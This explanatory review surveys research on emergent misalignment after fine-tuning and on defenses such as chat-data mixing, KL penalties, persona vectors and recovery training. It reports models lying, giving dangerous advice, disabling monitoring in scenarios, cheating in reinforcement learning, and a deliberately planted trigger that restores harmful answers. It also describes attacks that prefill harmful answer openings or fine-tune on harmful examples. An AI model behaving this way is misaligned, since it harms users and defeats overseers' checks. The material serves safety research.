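Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer Python requests with insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment. Unlike a loss of refusals, it makes the model give harmful answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model and found no strong change in how the model handled openly harmful requests.

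This kind of data is a hard test for mixing because every task example trains the model to mislead the user. The mixed-in examples also have to protect the model's general behavior, which covers far more situations than refusing does.

### Adding 5% chat data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defenses that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. They used four datasets of questions with subtly bad answers: insecure code, and legal, medical and security advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on one dataset at a time, for one pass over 5,400 examples.

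The researchers mixed ordinary chat examples into the task examples. These were harmless requests with helpful answers from WildGuardMix, a public collection. By default, they added about 270 chat examples, or 5% of the number of task examples.

They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. They also asked 30 held-out questions from the training domain to check whether the model had still learned the narrow bad behavior. The table gives the results for legal advice, including three other defenses explained below.

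| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Bad legal advice, no defense | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| With random chat data | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| With selected chat data | 0.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 2.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| With a persona vector | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
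| With inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 13.6% | 18.1% |

Random chat data removed about 90% of the broad misalignment but hardly changed the bad legal advice. A plausible reason is that the bad examples are all about law and the chat examples mostly aren't, so the model can lower its loss on both by misbehaving only on legal questions. Misbehavior can then return when a prompt resembles the bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

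Kaczér and colleagues count it as a success that the model still gives bad legal advice, because this shows that customers can still teach a model something unusual with the defense in place. A company worried about the bad legal advice would need to fix the task data. When the researchers trained on correct legal answers instead, only 0.3% of general answers and 0.4% of legal answers were misaligned.

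### Selecting chat data by the gap in loss

To find the most useful chat examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the aligned model with models they had deliberately misaligned. For each dataset, they used misaligned models trained on the other three, so the selection didn't depend on seeing the customer's data. They computed each model's loss on a chat answer, averaged over its tokens, and combined the results:

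score = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

If the aligned model's loss is 0.5, the misaligned models average 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The small constant ε keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Without it, losses of 0.02 and 0.04 would give a score of 1 instead of 0.17.

A high score means that an answer becomes much less likely when a model turns misaligned. Training on such an answer has little effect while the model is aligned, and corrects it more strongly once it starts to drift. DataRx, the method for choosing refusals from public datasets, instead selects answers that the model wouldn't yet give, which suits a model whose original behavior needs correcting.

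Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and Kaczér and colleagues noticed that training on them produced more incoherent answers to general questions. So they dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The next table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with 5% chat data in each mixture.

| Task data | 7B, no defense | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 32B, no defense | 32B, random | 32B, selected |
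|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 40.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 35.4% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. That is enough to show that chat data greatly reduced misalignment, but not to tell whether differences of a percentage point or two between random and selected data are real. Selected data did better on all four datasets with the 7-billion-parameter model, but on only two with the 32-billion-parameter model. With ten times as much chat data, the larger model's misalignment rate after medical training was 1.3% with random examples and 0.4% with selected ones.

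Removing refusals from the chat data may matter as much as selecting examples by score. When Kaczér and colleagues left the refusals in, high-scoring examples did no better on average than random ones with the smaller model. With the larger model, they did much worse than random ones, and 13.8% of its general answers were misaligned after legal training. The researchers didn't test random chat data with the refusals removed, so it is unclear how much the score contributes.

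In the experiments with harmless task data, clear refusals were among the most useful examples to mix in. Those experiments tested models on harmful requests, but Kaczér and colleagues did not. A model trained with their selected chat data might behave well in ordinary conversation but refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning.

Selecting the chat data had a clearer benefit for coherence. After legal training, raising the amount of random chat data from 5% to 20% increased the share of incoherent answers from 20.0% to 33.4%, while the same increase in selected data lowered it slightly, from 15.0% to 12.6%. Having the original model write the chat answers also reduced incoherence, to 14.5% with 5% chat data, but left about as much misalignment as random data did. All of these mixtures produced far more incoherent answers than the original model, which gave 1.1%.

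Even 1% chat data, about 54 examples, halved misalignment after legal training, whether the examples were random or selected. Scoring takes little compute, and a fine-tuning service can do it once and reuse the scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

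### Defenses that change the training method

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty measures how far the model's output probabilities on the task data have moved from the original model's. Adding it to the task loss kept answers coherent and prevented most of the misalignment. But it also reduced bad answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 8.7%, which suggests it hinders learning of whatever the customer is trying to teach the model.

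Kaczér and colleagues checked this with harmless arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings. For example, if plus and times swap meanings, 4 + 2 is 8. Plain fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 30.0%. Models trained with chat data reached 28.5% with random examples and 36.1% with selected ones, but the model trained with the KL penalty stayed at 0%. The original model gives the correct answers a very low probability, so learning them incurs a large penalty.

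The problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what a model already knows. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it.

Calculating the penalty on separate safety examples should avoid the conflict, because the task answers could then change freely. DER does this with output scores. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods, including a KL penalty on alignment data. The KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods, while just mixing the alignment data into training did not prevent misalignment.

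A persona vector is the difference between a model's average hidden states when it answers under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one. The developer adds this vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it. With this method, an average of 0.8% of the smaller model's general answers were misaligned across the four datasets, about the same as with selected chat data. The method also blocked most of the bad legal advice but didn't hinder the arithmetic or the Faroese questions.

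Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle but uses a system prompt. During training, the prompt describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant, so that the model learns to associate the bad answers with that prompt. The developer then removes it. This method had little effect on the smaller model. After training on the legal data, it reduced the larger model's broad misalignment from 40.8% to 4.5% and halved its bad answers to legal questions.

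Chat data therefore has its clearest advantage when a customer's task is unusual and the company doesn't want to interfere with it. If the company is also happy to block the bad advice, the KL penalty and the persona vector look better, and they left the models more coherent.

### Chat data during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding bad advice and insecure code. A defense for a fine-tuning service therefore needs to work with reinforcement learning too.

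In a small test, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a judge model rewarded correct answers in the required format. To add chat data, they alternated batches of this training with batches in which the model imitated chat answers. The table shows accuracy on 100 other problems, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Math accuracy |
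|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90.7% |
| With 5% chat data | 91.3% |
| With 20% chat data | 93.7% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With a KL penalty | 87.7% |
| With a weak persona vector | 66.0% |
| With a strong persona vector | 38.3% |

Chat data did not hurt math learning, and its apparent small benefit was within the variation between seeds. The persona vector, which had worked well when the model imitated written answers, prevented any improvement, probably because it made the model's own answers worse and left few good ones to reward.

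The test used harmless math problems and measured only math performance, so it remains unknown whether chat data would prevent misalignment when the rewards themselves favor bad advice.

### Mixtures that stayed misaligned

Other experiments found much less protection from chat data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal numbers of bad medical answers and conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. Of the model's coherent answers to general questions, 28.5% were still misaligned. The rate was 0.5% for Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, which was trained on half as many chat examples as bad medical ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding UltraChat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly.

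The form of fine-tuning could explain part of this. Epifano used the smallest possible LoRA, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. It can only add one fixed direction to the layer's output, with a strength that depends on the input, so it may be unable to confine bad behavior to medical questions. The chat data could matter too, since both disappointing results come from UltraChat, while Kaczér and colleagues used WildGuardMix. Training the same model with each dataset would test this.

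Epifano's other results suggest that the content of the added answers matters. The mixture already contained 6,849 UltraChat conversations. Adding 1,712 carefully written answers to questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 22.7%.

If a developer knows which examples are bad, correcting them works better than deleting them. Epifano took random subsets of the bad medical answers and either removed them or had another model replace them with accurate ones. The results are averages over three seeds.

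| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| One quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| One half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting bad answers leaves little to counteract the rest, while correcting them also adds good examples. Part of the benefit came simply from having more correct medical answers. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1% in the first three runs.

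### Mixing in the model's descriptions of itself

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific kind of chat data. They suspected that emergent misalignment disrupts the character a model acquires in post-training. When they asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" a hundred times, most gave varied answers that often failed to name the right developer.

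The researchers therefore interleaved training data that expresses unpopular tastes in art and music with answers in which GPT-4.1 describes itself. The data on tastes looks harmless, but training on it also causes emergent misalignment. They averaged four measures of misalignment: answers to open-ended questions, errors on a truthfulness test, and, in invented scenarios, willingness to disable monitoring and willingness to frame a colleague. Adding self-descriptions lowered this average more than adding ordinary chat data or using inoculation prompting did.

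Combining self-descriptions with inoculation prompting worked best, but the model also learned less of the unpopular taste it was supposed to acquire. Self-descriptions made up to a third of the mixture, far more than the 5% of chat data that Kaczér and colleagues used by default.

The evidence for an advantage over chat data comes from one model and one dataset. The defenses based on the model's self-image worked less well when GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code. The model still usually identified itself correctly after that training. Tagade and colleagues therefore propose that self-descriptions help most when fine-tuning has disrupted how the model describes itself, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

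### Repairing a model afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment after fine-tuning can train the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They needed 35 training steps, which they count as about 120 examples. After retraining on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to the insecure code.

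On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another field and interleaved chat data both seem mainly to reduce the spread of bad behavior, with less effect on the narrow behavior that caused it.

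Wang and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4o's hidden states may explain why so few examples are enough. They found a direction that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. Training on bad answers in one field may strengthen this "toxic persona" direction because the direction makes those answers more likely, and strengthening it affects answers on every subject. Training on good answers in almost any field would then weaken it.

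Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar pattern in three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving medical advice or summarizing financial texts, and made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from one combination at a time. Good answers from most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which combination had caused it.

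Harmless training does not always reduce misalignment, however. Tagade and colleagues taught misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-32B to count the words in a text. This reduced misalignment in models trained on unpopular tastes or risky financial advice, but not in one trained on bad medical advice. They suggest that further training repairs a model when it restores an ability that the bad data had damaged. Training on bad medical advice had slightly improved word counting, so that ability did not need restoring.

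Very fast repair can also be an artifact of answer length. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

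Epifano controlled for length and still found a strong repair, though with 1,712 examples instead of 40. Corrected versions of the bad medical answers lowered the model's misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. UltraChat conversations with answers of similar length lowered it only to 14.9%. Good advice in the affected field therefore repaired the model much better than ordinary chat did. Epifano did not expose the repaired models to bad advice again, so it is unknown whether they would have resisted it any better than Rao and colleagues' model did.

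## Whether the restored safety is deep or superficial

A model that refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning may still be easy to push into answering them again. Its refusals are deep if they persist when a harmful answer has already begun, when training continues without safety examples, and when the context changes. Most of the mixing experiments tested only plain requests right after training, so they provide little evidence about depth.

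### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Given the same 330 harmful requests used in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

When the researchers made the base version of the model start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve a very low attack success rate (ASR) just by making a few opening words likely.

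To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 that had lost its refusals. They fed these answers to the base and aligned models one token at a time and compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

KL at position t = sum over all tokens of p_aligned × log(p_aligned / p_base)

In both Llama and Gemma, the measured KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. To illustrate the difference in divergence, suppose the aligned model gives refusal words a probability of 96% at the first position and the base model gives them 20%. If all other words are grouped as one outcome, the KL divergence is about 1.39. If the two models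 give some word at position 30 probabilities of 50% and 45%, the same calculation gives about 0.005.

An attacker who controls the start of the answer can exploit this. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

The usual training methods explain the pattern. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scores give it little reason to change what would follow one. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

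P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If the first factor is 0.1% and the second is 90%, the model gives a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives a harmful answer 27% of the time.

### How fine-tuning disturbs the opening

When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

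Harmless data produced a similar pattern. After ten updates on SAMSum's chat summaries, the attack success rate was 22.1%, and it rose only to 25.5% by the end of training, after more than 600 updates. On a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may disturb refusals because the task examples open differently from the answers the model learned to give in earlier training. An aligned model tends to start helpful answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the task examples start directly with a summary or a query. The model assigns these direct openings a low probability, so the first updates are large and may also change how it begins refusals. This hypothesis fits He and colleagues' finding that examples answered with lists are unusually damaging.

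### Training on answers that start badly

If ordinary safety training barely affects the later tokens, developers can train on those tokens directly. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone, and otherwise they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before it, to train the model to break off and refuse. One example gives the first step of a bomb recipe and then continues, "I cannot fulfill your request." The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part.

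They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these recovery examples for ten passes, along with Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own answers. The loss on the recovery examples had a weight of 0.2 and the loss on the Alpaca instructions 0.8. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for several attacks before and after this training.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
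| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (an added string of characters) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as intended. The first two attacks closely resemble the training, so the other two are better evidence that the refusals became more robust in general. The GCG attack still worked about half as often as before. A judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary instructions slightly less often than before (49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%), but answers to such instructions are weak evidence about over-refusal.

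The experiment doesn't show what 256 ordinary refusals would have achieved, because it compares recovery training only with the original model. There is reason to expect less from them, since the model learns to predict each token of an ordinary refusal from only the request and any earlier words of the refusal. That can't directly teach it what to do after a harmful opening, so any improvement there would have to come from generalization. Mixing in ordinary refusals to preserve a model's safety may therefore restore only the opening words of its refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat would then still often give a harmful answer after an opening of five harmful tokens, as it did before fine-tuning.

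Written refusals can sometimes have wider effects. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, for example, Llama's refusals after replay largely persisted when its refusal direction was removed. But the model wrote the start of each answer itself, so the test doesn't show whether it could recover from a bad start. An easy way to find out would be to supply the first tokens of harmful answers to models trained with and without mixed-in refusals.

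The method of safety training can also affect how deep the safety goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference tuning with a staged curriculum. Averaged over three models, the curriculum suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard tuning did at positions 20 to 100, and the models trained with it better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

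Models also seem to have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The hidden states at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer went on. Shallow safety training may therefore leave a model able to detect a harmful answer without teaching it to stop.

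### Protecting the first tokens

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could also limit how much their data change the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues replace the ordinary loss at each position t with:

loss at t = −(2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log(p_new / p_original))

Here p_new and p_original are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give the target token, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by:

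weight = 2σ(βₜ × log(p_original / p_new))

At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. Once a target token is ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight is 0.02 if βₜ is 2, and 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. A high βₜ therefore nearly stops training on a token whose probability has already risen a lot. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

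They also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. The next table separates the effect of the warm-up from that of the new loss. It shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning. The runs in the last column started from the model that had already been through recovery training. None of the runs mixed in safety examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | New loss | New loss, warm-up | Ordinary loss after recovery training |
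|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K math | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |

On harmless data, the warm-up alone gave nearly all the benefit, which fits the finding that most of the damage happened in the first ten updates. Warm-up is also one of the easiest precautions available, and it barely changed math accuracy, which was 41.6% with it and 41.7% without it. Combining it with the new loss lowered accuracy to 37.4%. The new loss was far more useful against harmful examples. Warm-up didn't help there with the ordinary loss, but with the new loss it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 29.1% to 4.6%.

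The last column shows whether refusals survive further training. After recovery training, the model kept nearly all its refusals through harmless fine-tuning with no safety examples mixed in, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%. Without a comparison model trained on ordinary refusals, it is unclear how much of this durability came from the recovery examples and how much from additional safety training of any kind.

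Limiting changes to the opening tokens also shows how much of the model's safety depends on them. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ASR was 86.2% with a weak limit on every token, but only 4.6% with stronger limits on the first five. A strong limit on every token lowered the ASR to 0.5%, but the model learned poorly, solving only 2.1% of math problems after training on GSM8K.

### Misbehavior that returns in a familiar context

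Testing only plain requests can miss problems that appear when the context changes. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad data diluted with good data, the models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the bad data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. They then asked the models open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making quick money, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

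The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test, so two standard checks would have missed the problem. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, because that model misbehaved on some ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

A second experiment is closer to the usual way of mixing. The researchers combined insecure code with ordinary chat, which consisted of user messages from an Anthropic dataset and answers written by GPT-4.1. They asked the model eight standard questions, 100 times each, with and without a system prompt telling it to put its answer inside a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over several training runs.

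| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python-string prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python-string prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost normal unless the prompt called for the format of a Python string. With that prompt, a model trained on 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, and some misbehavior remained with only 5% insecure code. The questions were about topics such as gender roles and boredom, so the Python string format brought back broad misalignment as well as bad code.

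Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data changes both a model's general behavior and its behavior in contexts with particular cues, and that mixing in good data mostly reverses the general change. Mixing still makes misbehavior less common when those cues are present, but tests without them exaggerate the benefit.

Training on good data after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, left far less misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 chat examples. With the Python-string prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly 10 in 2,400, and these came from two of the eight questions. This fits the evidence that a model retains more of its safety training when that training comes last. The original GPT-4o had a rate of 0% with the same prompt, so the later training did not completely remove the effect of the insecure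 code.

Safety training on chats may not fully carry over to other kinds of tasks. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic with models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Cues can be hard to guess without the training data. Tagade and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described itself normally until they asked it to respond as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that were consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography and written in an unusual format. When they asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, but it showed no unusual behavior otherwise. But a company that runs a fine-tuning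 service has the customer's data and can put its safety questions in the same format.

A model fine-tuned on refusals can still answer harmful requests that contain a trigger if someone deliberately trains it to. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contained a three-word trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The model's attack success rate was 7.6% without the trigger and 90.9% with it.

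These experiments all used bad training data, so they don't show that harmless task data creates hidden misalignment. The closest evidence on harmless data is that models trained on math mixed with safety examples refused plain harmful requests but answered some harmful requests written as math problems. Passing a safety test after mixing does not prove that a model has no hidden bad behavior.

### Was the safety suppressed or erased?

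Refusals often return after very little training, possibly because fine-tuning had only suppressed them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples in which the assistant calls itself an absolutely obedient agent. After ten updates, the model failed to refuse 99.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 0%. Ten further updates on ten refusals that the original model had written for other requests reduced the failure rate to 0.77%.

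Some researchers argue that ten examples could hardly erase the effects of extensive safety training, or ten more recreate them. They think the model kept what it had learned but stopped applying it. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects this to shallow safety training, since a small repair can undo the damage if fine-tuning disturbs only the first few tokens.

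But the quick recovery has other possible explanations. The ten refusals may have taught the model to refuse almost everything. One of them declines to explain how to evict a tenant legally, and AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't detect over-refusal. The model was also only ten training steps away from its aligned state, after fine-tuning on data designed to make it obey, so the result may not hold after thousands of steps on math problems. And a base model gives mostly safe answers when its first words are a refusal, so a few refusals might work quickly even on a model with no safety training left.

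Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can retain facts it seems to have forgotten. They trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% when they retrained the model after the first 150 updates, and still 96% when they did so at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so the model must have retained them.

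Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that facts can be both suppressed and erased, at different speeds. In some of their runs, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. They explain this with a simplified model, in which the collapse follows approximately:

rate of change of each old hidden state ≈ −α × average gradient for the new facts

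Here α measures how much the model's representations of different facts have in common. The hidden states for old facts all move in the same direction, so the differences between them survive, but the output layer now favors the kinds of answers found in the new data. Later in training, this shared movement starts to interfere with the new facts too, so training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss of old facts. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

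Refusals might follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states for harmful requests move toward compliance, which looks much like a shared shift. If so, a few safety examples would repair the early damage but might not restore what a model loses over many rounds of training. This hasn't been shown for refusals, which are a general tendency rather than a set of separate facts.

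A competing explanation is that models drift back toward their pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. They then ask how the fit to each dataset changes when a small amount of new data is added. In simplified form, their theorem gives:

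(loss of fit to safety data) / (loss of fit to pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of safety data)

If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, further fine-tuning worsens the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the smaller dataset as the weaker spring, which stretches further under the same pull. They report that performance fell quickly until models had returned to their pretraining behavior, and slowly after that. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

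The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary fine-tuning. It describes a model that fits the pretraining, safety and new data together, whereas a user normally trains only on the new data. It also relates the damage to the sizes of the datasets, but He and colleagues found that 100 carefully selected harmless examples did far more damage than 100 random ones, so a complete explanation would have to include the content of the new data.

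### An experiment to separate the explanations

How quickly refusals return doesn't show whether the restored safety is deep or superficial, because a model might learn refusals just as quickly from scratch. A better experiment would adapt Zheng and colleagues' biography test, using refusals that nobody could infer from general knowledge.

Researchers could invent 400 substances and randomly label 200 as forbidden and the rest as permitted. They would train an aligned model to refuse questions about the forbidden substances and answer questions about the permitted ones. A control model would get the same safety training, but without the questions about substances. The researchers would then train both models on harmless math until the first no longer refused questions about the forbidden substances. They would then retrain both to refuse questions about 100 of the forbidden substances and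 answer questions about 100 of the permitted ones.

The test would use the remaining 200 names. If fine-tuning on math had only suppressed the original training, the first model should again refuse questions about the forbidden substances in this half and answer questions about the others, while the control could only guess. If the original training had been erased, the two models should do equally badly. Repeating the test after different amounts of math would show whether suppression becomes erasure, as Palit and colleagues found for facts.

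Erasure alone wouldn't confirm that models drift back toward their pretrained behavior, since math training could also change them in some new way. To test for drift, the researchers would compare the first model's output probabilities with the base model's throughout the math training. Ji and colleagues' account predicts that the two will become more alike on prompts unrelated to math.

A list of invented names is more like a set of facts than a general tendency to refuse harm, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with real categories of harm. For example, they could retrain the model to refuse fraud and malware requests, then test it on weapons and harassment. The control would be a base model trained on the same math and the same few refusals. It would probably refuse some weapons and harassment requests too, so the evidence for suppression would be the difference between the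 two models' refusal rates.
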